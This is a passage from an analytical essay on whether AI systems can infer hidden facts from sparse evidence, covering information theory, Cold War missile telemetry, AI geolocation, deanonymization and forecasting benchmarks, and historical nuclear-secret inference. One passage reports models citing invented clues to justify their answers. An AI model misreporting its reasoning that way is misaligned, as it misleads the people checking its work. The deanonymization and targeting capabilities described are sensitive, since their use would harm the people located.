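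A programmer writes a script that attaches to every intercept a list of the shelters that had thunder at that minute. The clerk who reads the intercepts can now narrow the field to 4 shelters, so the usable information has risen from 0 bits to 4. The mutual information is still 4 bits, because the script only moved information to where the clerk could use it.

Xu and colleagues' own example is an encrypted message whose encryption key is public. In theory, anyone with unlimited computing power can recover the text, so the encrypted version has as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the plain one. But a person reading the encrypted version learns almost nothing, and decryption takes the usable information from about zero to whatever the text reveals. (A perfectly secret cipher is different, because there the mutual information itself is zero.)

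Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to datasets, states more carefully that processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable, so the theorem still holds. The two papers differ only in wording, because the theorem concerns mutual information, not usable information.

This reconciles much of the larger dispute, because the theorem leaves room for an analyst who can use more models, as a superhuman analyst could in practice. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) draws the same distinction between the information data contain and the information an observer can extract, for AI in fundamental physics. It adds that even the order in which data arrive can change what an observer with limited computing power learns.

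Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, arguing that computation alone can create information useful to a limited observer. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games from the rules alone. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules are short and everything else follows from them, yet its neural network contains a great deal that people did not know.

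AlphaZero, however, learned the consequences of rules it already had. An AI system could similarly work out the consequences of known physics and engineering, and so bring far better background knowledge to a case than any human expert, without making any new observations. It could not learn this way which shelter a crew chose tonight, because that does not follow from any rules.

Finzi and colleagues also describe data that no realistic analyst can use. Cryptographers believe they can build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random to anyone who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing time. Suppose a crew picks each night's shelter with such a generator. A long enough record of past shelters would in principle determine all future ones, but even an analyst far more capable than any human would see only noise. So even when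 evidence contains much more information than humans can use, a superhuman analyst may not be able to extract it.

Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated evidence, but Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from examples when the set of models is not too complex. The error typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. A service could in principle measure how much its analysts, or an AI system, extract from a given kind of file. But each example needs a known answer, so the method works far better for identifying vehicles in photographs than for finding secret weapons programmes, of which there have been few.

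### Adding up weak clues

Part of the gap may consist of clues too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose a clue is 1.2 times as probable if a rival has a hidden programme as if it does not. At even odds it would raise the probability from 50 to 55 percent, and most analysts would reasonably ignore it. But the odds multiply, so a hundred independent clues of this strength give

$$1.2^{100} \approx 83 \text{ million}$$

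A machine that reads every shipping record, job advertisement and conference programme might find a hundred clues to a hidden programme in material that human analysts already have. If each clue independently contributed about a quarter of a bit of evidence, the hundred together would supply about 26 bits. An analyst who began with odds of a million to one against the programme would need about 20 bits to reach even odds, and with 26 would end at about 83 to 1 in favour.

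If the hundred reports merely repeat what ten sources said, however, there are only ten independent clues, and they multiply the odds by

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6$$

The final odds are about 1 to 160,000, so the programme remains very unlikely. Counting ten clues as a hundred overstates the odds by a factor of 13 million.

Small errors in the likelihood ratio matter nearly as much. If the true ratio is 1.1 rather than 1.2, a hundred clues multiply the odds by only about 14,000, which leaves them at about 73 to 1 against instead of 83 to 1 in favour. To tell 1.1 from 1.2, an analyst would need records of many states, some with hidden programmes and some without.

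The analyst must also count the clues that did not turn up. Suppose each trace appears independently, 60 percent of the time if the programme exists and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. Finding a trace multiplies the odds that the programme exists by 1.2, and failing to find it multiplies them by 0.8. An analyst who looked for two hundred traces, found a hundred and counted only those would multiply the odds by about 83 million. Counting all two hundred results divides the original odds by about 60, because finding half the traces is what one would expect if there were no programme.

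An analyst should also be suspicious when clues like these all agree. Even if the programme exists, ten independent traces would all appear in only about one case in 170, and a hundred would all appear in less than one in a billion trillion. When a hundred weak clues all point the same way, by far the most likely reason is that they share a few sources.

A superhuman analyst could do this bookkeeping much better than people, because it could read everything, keep track of where each report came from and remember what it failed to find. It could also make the same errors on a much larger scale if it wrongly treated thousands of faint clues as independent.

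### Reading telemetry without a key

Background knowledge is the second source of information, and its effect is clear in telemetry, the measurements a machine radios back to its engineers during a test. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's claims, one commenter gave a megabyte of telemetry as an example of data that contain real information and compress easily but are useless to an outsider. You might discover that every twentieth byte begins a four-byte number that changes slowly, but you could not tell whether it was a temperature or a pressure, which units it used, or whether it was a raw voltage that needs a conversion table. The commenter argued that more of the same data would not generally help. Engineers decode unknown formats by interacting with the system, for example by entering a known value and seeing which bytes change.

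American analysts faced nearly this problem during the Cold War, when they intercepted telemetry from Soviet missile tests. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) lists the difficulties, starting with establishing that a signal was telemetry and which test it came from. In 1964 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published David Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret account of the analysts' methods. The analysts had no key showing which channel recorded which measurement and no calibrations to convert a trace into units. Their stations also usually missed the start of the flight because the missile was still below the horizon.

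The analysts began with the quantities any liquid-fuelled missile must measure, including acceleration, the pressure in its thrust chamber, the pressures on either side of its fuel pumps and the speed of the turbine that drives the pumps. They searched the Soviet telemetry for counterparts of the readings they knew from American flights, then tested each guess against physics.

Acceleration was the easiest to identify. Suppose a stage weighs $W_0$ at ignition, burns $w$ pounds of propellant per second and has constant thrust $T$. After $t$ seconds it weighs $W_0 - wt$, so its acceleration $a$, measured in units of gravity, is $T/(W_0 - wt)$. This rearranges to the equation that Brandwein gives:

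$$a\,(K_1 - t) = K_2, \qquad K_1 = \frac{W_0}{w}, \quad K_2 = \frac{T}{w}$$

A trace that follows this curve is almost certainly acceleration. A trace that doesn't follow the curve but has the same small wobbles as the acceleration is a good candidate for the chamber pressure, since the pressure produces the thrust. Engine shutdown helped to identify other traces, because the pressures in the propellant system fall to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to stop.

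If the trace is uncalibrated and shows acceleration multiplied by an unknown constant, that constant also multiplies $K_2$ in the equation but leaves $K_1$ unchanged. The analysts could therefore use the shape of the curve to recover the ratio of the stage's weight to its fuel consumption, but not the thrust per pound of fuel burned each second.

In Brandwein's example, the second stage burned for 145 seconds. Extending the acceleration curve showed that the acceleration would have become infinite 58 seconds after shutdown, when the weight would have reached zero. The empty stage and its payload must therefore have weighed 58/145, or 40 percent, as much as the propellant. Analysts could work out this ratio for a secret missile without knowing any absolute weights.

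Analysts needed a reference from outside the trace to work out absolute sizes. Occasionally the atmosphere carried signals from a missile still on its launch pad, where an accelerometer reads exactly one unit of gravity, and they used that reading to calibrate the rest of the flight. The rate at which fuel sloshes depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, so an analyst who knew the acceleration could calculate the diameter. Analysts also found that the long pipe feeding propellant from the upper tank vibrated like an organ pipe, more slowly the longer it was. They could therefore estimate the length of the lower tank, which was close to that of the pipe.

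A calibrated accelerometer let the analysts determine $K_2$, which depends mainly on propellant chemistry, and so narrow down what the missile burned. Once they also knew the size of the tanks, they could work out the fuel consumption, and with it the stage's weight and thrust. Brandwein noted that one success led to another in this way, and that a mistake would affect every later result that relied on it.

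The forum commenter was therefore right about units but largely wrong about meaning. The analysts could not interact with the missile, but they knew rocket engineering, and events such as shutdown and stage separation gave them some of the information an experiment would have. A superhuman analyst with better physics might have learned more from the same tapes. Brandwein mentions that the whole missile's vibration ought to reveal its stiffness, and hence something about its size and weight, but that the structure was too complex for analysts to learn much from it. The limit there seems to have been analysis rather than data, and modern computers would probably do better. None of this works if the adversary encrypts its telemetry, as the National Security Archive (2020) believes most nations now do.

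### A missile that was either large or small

Brandwein's second article, *The SS-8 Controversy*, describes how telemetry left open the most important fact about a Soviet missile, its size. The Soviet Union began testing the new intercontinental missile, which the Americans called the SS-8, in April 1961. Brandwein compares judging its size from telemetry to judging a car from its dashboard instruments, which would show that it had an internal combustion engine but not whether the engine belonged in a Volkswagen or a Cadillac. By early 1963 the official estimate was that the missile weighed either about 160,000 pounds, with a 3,500-pound warhead, or about 660,000 pounds, with a 17,500-pound warhead.

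Those who thought the missile was large, chiefly in the Air Force, argued that Moscow needed a large missile and pointed to Soviet leaders' boasts of enormous warheads. Contractors had also calculated from observations of one missile re-entering the atmosphere that its nose cone weighed about 25,000 pounds, but they had assumed a particular shape.

Those who favoured the small missile relied on several weak clues. The pressure in the second-stage engine fell to zero in 0.16 to 0.18 seconds, which indicated a small engine on a curve drawn mostly from American engines. The engine's telemetry resembled that of a Soviet space-rocket stage whose thrust the analysts already knew. The tests were also too close together for a very large rocket, once only three days apart. Each clue had another possible explanation. For instance, the Air Force side showed that a different valve could shut down a large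 engine just as fast. The small-missile side admitted these weaknesses but thought that so many different indicators pointing the same way justified high confidence.

They were right. Two expert panels sided with them in 1963, and in November 1964 the Soviets paraded the missile through Moscow, where its size showed that the warhead section weighed between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds. The clues were reasonably independent, since a quick valve would not also explain a short interval between launches, and they had pointed to the correct answer before the parade. Brandwein blames the long argument on people who gave a presumed Soviet requirement more weight than the data.

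One case with a known outcome cannot show how often such reasoning succeeds. The same files also give reason for caution, because one of the panels found that the evidence on the SS-7, a slightly earlier missile that everybody agreed was small, was not much better than the evidence on the SS-8. Nobody had argued about the SS-7 because analysts were expecting a small missile when it appeared.

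## How AI systems compare with human experts on sparse evidence

The analysts who thought the SS-8 was small turned out to be right, but nobody knows how much more a better analyst would have found in the same tapes. Finding out would take many cases with known answers and an analyst better than the best people. AI systems now offer a rough substitute for such an analyst on some tasks, like working out where someone took a photograph, where the writer of some posts lives or what will happen next month. Researchers can compare the systems' answers with those of skilled humans.

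If an AI system beats the best human experts on the same evidence, the evidence must have contained at least that much more information than the experts extracted. If the AI ties or loses, the result is harder to interpret, because the AI and the experts may both be close to the limit of what the evidence can show, or both far below it.

An AI system can outperform human experts in two ways. It may reach a conclusion that no expert could have reached, or it may quickly reach one that any expert would have reached after a month in the archive. An intelligence service gains from both, since it usually holds more material than its staff can read. But it probably assigns its best people to the questions it cares about most, such as where a rival keeps its warheads, and gives them as much time as they need. Faster reading helps less with those questions, so it matters there whether AI can infer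 more than experts can.

### Placing a photograph

The most direct tests appear in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. In one test, models had to say where 6,000 photographs from the image site Flickr were taken. The researchers hid each photograph's location tag, which was known to be accurate. For each location, the models saw a single image and had no search tools. Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups.

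Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on this test, had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7 percent of the photographs within 1 km of their true location. No humans took the test. Anthropic instead compared the models with published results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players mark on a map where they think a Google Street View scene is. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division, the best 0.01 percent, and 1,714 km for those in the much lower Gold Division. Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at placing outdoor photographs.

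A circle with a radius of 37 km covers one part in 35,000 of the world's land, and one with a radius of 151 km covers 17 times as much. The difference is about 4 bits of information, so if the model and the best players had seen the same pictures, the model would have halved the remaining area about four more times.

But they did not see the same pictures. The players could turn and move through their scenes, which gave them more information than a single photograph. On the other hand, people tend to photograph places worth visiting, which are probably easier to recognise than a random stretch of road. Nobody can say how far these differences cancel out.

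For the investigative group Bellingcat, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested Anthropic's claim in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, using 52 photographs that had never appeared online. The best models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km of the true location, and several models placed at least 10 within 1 km. None came close to finding the exact spot every time. Postma and Ramalho concluded that the models could narrow a search faster than a person under some conditions, but that humans were still necessary, especially in military work, where a wrong location can kill people.

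Humans still lead in other comparisons. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, against 4,770 for the better of the two finalists in each round. Those scores correspond to errors of about 207 km for the model and 70 km for the finalists. The finalists had only a minute per round, but unlike the models, they could use a map. Counting the better of two guesses also favors the humans. Mythos Preview was not tested.

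Georgia Tech reported in July 2026 that a team of three expert players, including the reigning world champion Radu Casapu, scored 96 percent on its own benchmark, against 90 percent for the best model. In the paper behind that report, *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), the three experts named the right country in 97.3, 96.7 and 90.0 percent of scenes. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 91.2 percent, slightly ahead of one expert, and it was older than the models in Anthropic's test. Casapu thinks that only a handful of players can still beat the best models, and that soon there may be none.

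The room for improvement on human experts depends on how precise the answer must be. The champion names the wrong country for less than 3% of photographs, so no intelligence could do much better at this. The best model misses the right square kilometre about three-quarters of the time, and many of those photographs may contain nothing that distinguishes one street from the next. The gains over human experts seem to be in finding the right region or town. That would often be too coarse for a military planner, since a missile field can be 25 km across.

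The models in Anthropic's test had no tools, so reading and search during the test can't explain the result. Anthropic attributes the jump between its model generations to better vision and more knowledge of the world. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Two weaker models fixed on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand, and one of them eventually guessed Melbourne. Mythos 5 did better mainly because it knew about more pubs. This is background knowledge in the sense used in earlier sections, and the model gained it through low-effort reading long before the test.

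Mao and colleagues' models also seem to have relied more on recognizing places than on gathering clues and reasoning from them. The models could walk along the street to look for signs, but the best ones hardly moved. Opus 4.8 scored higher, 4,646 points, when it could not move at all. Web search improved the scores of only 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds and 4 of 13 on another set of locations, partly because some models used up their allotted steps on searching. An earlier benchmark of 13 models, *Where on Earth?* (2025), likewise found that neither search nor longer reasoning reliably improved answers when a picture contained few clues.

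We can't tell from the models' explanations how they reach their answers. Talreja and colleagues asked experts and models to list the clues behind each guess about where a picture was taken, then scored how well the lists agreed with an expert's. Experts scored 57 out of 100 against one another, and the best model scored 44. A language model that knew the location but never saw the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible clues, and some small models that did see the picture scored only slightly more. James Hays, one of the researchers, believes the models recognise a place first and then look for supporting evidence, some of which they make up.

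An AI analyst that reaches correct answers but cites false evidence for them would be a serious problem for an intelligence service. Suppose it identifies a site correctly but cites a fence that isn't in the image. A colleague who checks the fence will reject a correct answer, and one who doesn't check may later count the fence as a separate clue. The service would have to judge the analyst by its record on solved cases, but there are few solved cases of hidden weapons programmes.

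### Finding people from what they write

Anthropic also tested whether models could tell where people live from a week of their Twitter posts, using 1,697 users from a 2010 research collection that hides their names. The researchers knew roughly where each person lived from location tags, which the models did not see. The median error ranged from about 20 km for the best models to 31 km for the weakest, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived.

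The collection has been public for years, so the models might have memorized it. To check, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than guessing New York.

At least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8 percent, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had named a street, a venue or a college hall. Anthropic considers another 23 to be mostly lucky guesses, in which the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby. The models inferred the locations of the other 17, about 1 percent of all users, from less direct evidence such as slang, local events and sports teams. A hurried human reader might well have missed these inferences.

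This test also lacks a human comparison, but it gives some idea of where the ceiling might be. The models' scores were much closer together than on photographs, perhaps because most of the models had already extracted nearly everything the posts contained. The results are also compatible with Anthropic's suggestion that its restrictions on what the models could search for may have held the scores down.

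A third test comes closest to the kind that could settle the dispute, because Anthropic could compute the best possible score. It used a language model to write the posts of invented people in two fictional protest movements, and asked models to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. Each of the 200 tasks contained limited evidence, so a perfect score was very probably impossible. Mythos Preview came closest to the theoretical maximum at every difficulty level but did not reach it. Kimi K3, an open-weights Chinese model, did about as well as the leaders on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the invented people were more careful and there was more irrelevant material.

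Reading speed alone doesn't explain that pattern, because both models could read everything. They differed in how well they used sparse evidence, which suggests that a better analyst could have found more. But the test measures how far AI systems are from the ceiling, and no human experts took it. The invented posts were also repetitive and somewhat unnatural, so Anthropic treats the results only as a comparison between models.

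The clearest advantage of AI systems over people is speed. A median task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to complete an assessment. Anthropic argues that, until now, the effort that analysis takes has protected many people, programmes and facilities more than secrecy has.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of language models on anonymous accounts from real websites. The best result was 68 percent recall (the share of true matches found) at 90 percent precision (the share of reported matches that were correct), while the best method without a language model found almost nobody. In another experiment, an AI agent identified 226 of 338 people from edited versions of their online profiles, at a cost of one to four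 dollars each. On a harder task that required 99 percent precision, recall was 2.8 percent.

Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly don't exceed human ability. The models pick up the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but do in minutes what might take the investigator hours. In one experiment, search alone found 4.4 percent of the matches at 99 percent precision. Adding a stage in which models reasoned about the evidence raised this to 45.1 percent, though people could probably have done that reasoning too.

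The figures overstate what such a system would achieve against someone who was hiding. Researchers can only check answers for people whose identities they can establish, and many of those people had publicly linked their own accounts. In most of the experiments, everyone also had a match in the database. An analyst looking for a secret programme doesn't know whether one exists, and when there usually isn't one, most of the matches that even a good system reports will be false.

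One anecdote suggests that a model can identify an author from a short passage, which few people can do. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus 4.7 Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper gave the model part of an unpublished column, with no identifying information, and it named her. It also recognised her from a school progress report and a piece of fiction. When she tried the same with friends who had published little, it sometimes named other people in their circle. Piper's test was informal, and she has published a great deal. The model's explanations were often wrong, so here too it seems to have recognised a pattern that it could not describe.

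### Forecasting and irreducible error

Forecasting has the best human comparisons, because many people have practised it under careful scoring. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves and can't be removed, and that trained people are already close to the minimum possible error. An earlier section split a forecaster's average penalty into a part due to the uncertainty that the evidence leaves for anyone and a part due to using the wrong probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor were in effect claiming that the second part is small for trained forecasters.

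*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, cites research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, so much of what looked like chance to regular forecasters was predictable. It is still unclear how much the superforecasters miss.

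In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of questions about future events. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These are harder to answer by looking up statistics than the benchmark's other questions, which come from economic and similar data series.

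The institute added that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used human forecasters from two years earlier. Those 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research had shown that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also complained that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, were better suited to a sports database. In an earlier round, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, which suggests that it was largely copying them.

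Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its first objection is sound. If the superforecasters of 2024 did worse than a team would do today, matching them shows less than it seems to. The objection about copying market prices matters even more for hidden facts, such as the number of warheads in a bunker, because they have no market price to copy.

The company also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters had beaten the market on those decisions. Such questions are narrow and a poor test of what an AI system can do on its own, since the market price already reflects most of what anyone knows.

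The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the frozen baseline because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems at the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027. It later reported the results of a tournament, held from January to April 2026, in which ten professionals and the leading bots forecast the same 99 questions. The bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points worse per question than the professionals', with a 95 percent interval from 4.87 worse to 2.37 better. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

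The scores are roughly 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point gap means the bots gave that outcome a probability about 18 percent lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, and a 1.25-point gap means about 1 percent lower.

The bots did worse in the individual comparison than in the team comparison, with nine of the ten professionals finishing above every bot. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because, with so many individuals, luck will put some of them in the wrong order. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots did better, their margin was often larger.

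AI has gained further since then. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written later that year, claims that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for it still thought these systems were worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Analysts face many such questions, for example what a rival would do if it knew its submarines had been found.

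In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies makes the case that AI's strength in forecasting is mostly the ability to read a lot quickly. He says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. The company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks people often use judgment as a substitute for analysis that would take too long, so a machine that can do the analysis needs less judgment. He also cautions that the tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

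If he is right, some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible depends on how much a forecaster has read. The election results were public, but they were practically useless to a human forecaster who had one day and couldn't read Amharic. An AI system that reads them has less irreducible error than that person does.

### Why a tie fits both views

A tie between AI systems and trained people would fit two different views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it because chance in the events limits how well either can do. Someone who thinks humans are far from that limit would also expect a tie at some point, as AI systems improve and overtake them.

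The scores cannot distinguish these cases, because an average penalty doesn't show how much of it was unavoidable. Comparing the two groups doesn't help either. If they have the same evidence, the irreducible part cancels out when one subtracts one group's penalty from the other's:

$$\text{penalty}_{\text{AI}} - \text{penalty}_{\text{human}} = \text{cost}_{\text{AI}} - \text{cost}_{\text{human}}$$

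Part of the penalty for both the AI system and the human expert comes from using the wrong probabilities. A head-to-head contest measures only the difference between these two parts, so it cannot show how large either one is.

The trend over time is more informative. If the ceiling is just above human performance, the gap should close and stay near zero, whereas with a much higher ceiling AI systems should pull ahead and keep widening their lead. The September cup result fits a much higher ceiling slightly better, but the trend is still hard to read. Metaculus had run four earlier tournaments without seeing clear improvement, so most of the progress against its professionals came at once, when the gap fell from 20 points to 1.25. If the bots finish 10 or 20 points ahead of fresh human teams in the next few tournaments, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed.

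The width of Metaculus's interval implies that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question. Forecasters who have the same evidence and make full use of it must give the same probabilities, and so get the same score on every question. At least one team therefore either missed something or had read less than the other.

This still doesn't show that the professionals fell short. If they had been perfect, bots that disagreed with them this much should have trailed by about 1.7 points on average, which is close to the actual 1.25. But the data fit equally well with two equally good teams that were both far from perfect and made different mistakes. With this much scatter, measuring the gap to within a point either way would take about 1,300 questions, and the tournament had 99.

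Even a firm result on forecasting would apply only partly to hidden facts, which are secrets rather than mysteries in Nye's sense. The best achievable accuracy could be low for forecasting and high for questions about weapon designs. The opposite is also possible, because people who write forecasting questions choose topics with public evidence, while a state that hides a programme tries to leave none.

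### A test with a known ceiling

To settle how much room for improvement there is, researchers would need tasks that resemble real intelligence problems but have a best possible score they can calculate. They can build such tasks by generating the evidence with a program, as in Anthropic's account-linking test. Whoever writes the program knows how probable each clue is under each hypothesis, and can use Bayes' rule to calculate the best conclusion anyone could draw.

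Missile telemetry would suit this method well. The equations that Brandwein's colleagues used are public, so a simulator could generate a thousand hypothetical missiles and the traces each would transmit, with realistic noise and gaps. Researchers could calculate how closely the traces determine each missile's weight, then give the same traces to rocket engineers and AI systems. The engineers should have plenty of time, because otherwise the test would again fail to distinguish deeper inference from faster reading.

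The missile field example helps in interpreting the results. The files held 4 bits, and the human analysts had extracted 1. If an AI system extracted 2.5 bits from the same files, the humans missed at least 1.5 bits that a better analyst could find, and neither found the remaining 1.5. If the humans had instead extracted 3.8 of the 4 bits, superhuman analysis could add almost nothing on that kind of question, and the service should spend its money on better sensors.

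A simulation contains only the kinds of clue that its author thought of, so it would leave out the accidents that often decide real cases, such as a careless remark or a photograph meant to show something else. Researchers would also need old intelligence files whose answers are now known. The SS-8 papers would be a natural choice, with everything after early 1963 removed. Nobody can compute how much could be inferred from such a file, but if an AI system clearly outperformed the original analysts, that would show they had missed something.

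Tests that use real files may measure a model's memory instead of its inference. A model trained on accounts of the 1964 parade could recall that the missile was small and produce a convincing analysis of the telemetry that leads to that conclusion. Anthropic's check with the bare pseudonyms suggests one safeguard: ask the question without the evidence and see whether the model can still answer it. If it can, researchers would have to disguise the case by changing names and rescaling the figures, or use records that governments released after the model finished training.

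The test would also need cases with nothing to find. If every file concealed a weapons programme, an analyst who always suspected one would get a perfect score.

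## Weapon designs and performance

Background knowledge should help an analyst more with weapon designs than with almost any other secret, because anyone who knows enough physics can work out part of a design without a spy or a leak.

The size of that part depends on whether the intelligence service wants to know if a design could work at all, which of the workable designs its adversary chose, or how well the finished weapon performs. In the historical cases, it differs considerably among these three questions.

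### A bomb designed in the library

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from unclassified literature. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of further states would get the bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but not classified information. Their weapon had to be powerful enough to matter militarily even if a small country built only a few. National Security Archive (2025) has published documents on the project.

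The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years. The weapon they designed was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Nobody built the weapon, and government reviewers have blacked out the report's main conclusions, so the main evidence that the design would have worked is the judgment of experts who knew how real bombs work. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of publications on explosives and nuclear physics. They reported possible security leaks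 in the open literature and at the laboratory, but the reviewers removed the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the design came from physics and how much from leaks.

Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

The experiment produced a design that some state could have used, but it could not show which design a particular state had chosen. The physicists chose a plutonium weapon over a simpler uranium one, partly because it was the more challenging problem. Two reviewers of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, while the experiment was under way. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but they learned from the fallout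 that it had used uranium.

### Four metals and a share price

In the early 1950s the United States kept the fuel for its hydrogen bombs secret. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, asked a colleague what it was, but the colleague refused to tell him. By his own account, Alchian then listed the candidate metals, found their producers in a government yearbook, and followed those companies' share prices. Of these companies, only the Lithium Corporation of America saw its shares rise. In January 1954 he circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it. On 1 March the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel.

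The memorandum is lost, and Alchian told the story decades later. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspaper price lists. Alchian remembered the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Newhard found that it fell to $3.50 in mid-September and ended the year at $5.125, slightly below where it started. The price reached $8.875 just before the test and $13.125 three weeks afterwards. Alchian was right about lithium, but most of the rise he remembered came after the date he gave for the memorandum.

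Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether the rise in late 1953 was larger than chance would explain. He found that it was from mid-November to mid-December, compared with the share's behaviour in the first seven months of that year. But when he included data from after the test in his measure of normal behaviour, he found little evidence of an unusual rise before the end of March 1954. The company's ordinary business may also explain the rise. On 30 November it reported earnings of 26 cents a share for nine months, up from 3 cents a year earlier, when makers of grease and ceramics were buying more lithium.

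One of the four shares had to do best, so Alchian's method would have named the right metal one time in four even if prices carried no information about the bomb. His success is therefore only four times as likely if the right metal's share always does best as it is if prices carry no information.

Most of the information came from sources other than share prices. Picking one element out of about 90 takes 6.5 bits, and by the time Alchian had a list of four, only 2 bits remained. Physics could shorten the list, but the last 2 bits depended on the government's choice, which could affect share prices only through people who knew or guessed it. At the time the law did little to stop insiders trading on what they knew. In 1952 *Popular Science* called lithium "the H Bomb metal", and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb.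 By then a careful newspaper reader could have identified lithium without looking at share prices.

### The article that a court stopped

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, described how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the core of the article had never appeared in print. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same material in public sources.

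Warren (1979), the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government. He found that public information "suggests a number of possible designs" for a hydrogen bomb, but that no public source correctly described the type the United States used. Warren was judging between experts who flatly disagreed, so his finding is weaker evidence than a technical study would be.

Morland seems to have got from the shortlist to the answer. The Christian Science Monitor's *A bomb that backfired*, a hostile 1981 review of his book, accepts that his version was probably accurate. It attributes his success to research in public sources and to "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists". Livermore had guarded against this kind of help by letting Dobson and his colleagues communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because Frank worried about raised eyebrows and surprised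 expressions. An expert's involuntary reaction to a guess can supply up to one bit of information, so three well-chosen guesses could reduce a shortlist of eight designs to one.

The lawsuit confirmed the guess. The physicist Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the American bomb programme, swore that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and Warren quoted him in a published court opinion. Alchian had probably learned that his own guess was close when RAND ordered the share-price memorandum withdrawn. In both cases a person without access to the secret produced a good hypothesis, and the secret's owner helped to verify it.

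The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described similar ideas. Morland's article appeared that November.

But Warren's opinion also mentions a French team in the late 1930s whose equation for the nuclear chain reaction left out an elementary step. Other physicists took about a year to notice the omission. A superhuman analyst would presumably make fewer such oversights. It could reach the shortlist much sooner, and might include designs that no human outsider had thought of.

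### Facts that are secret only together

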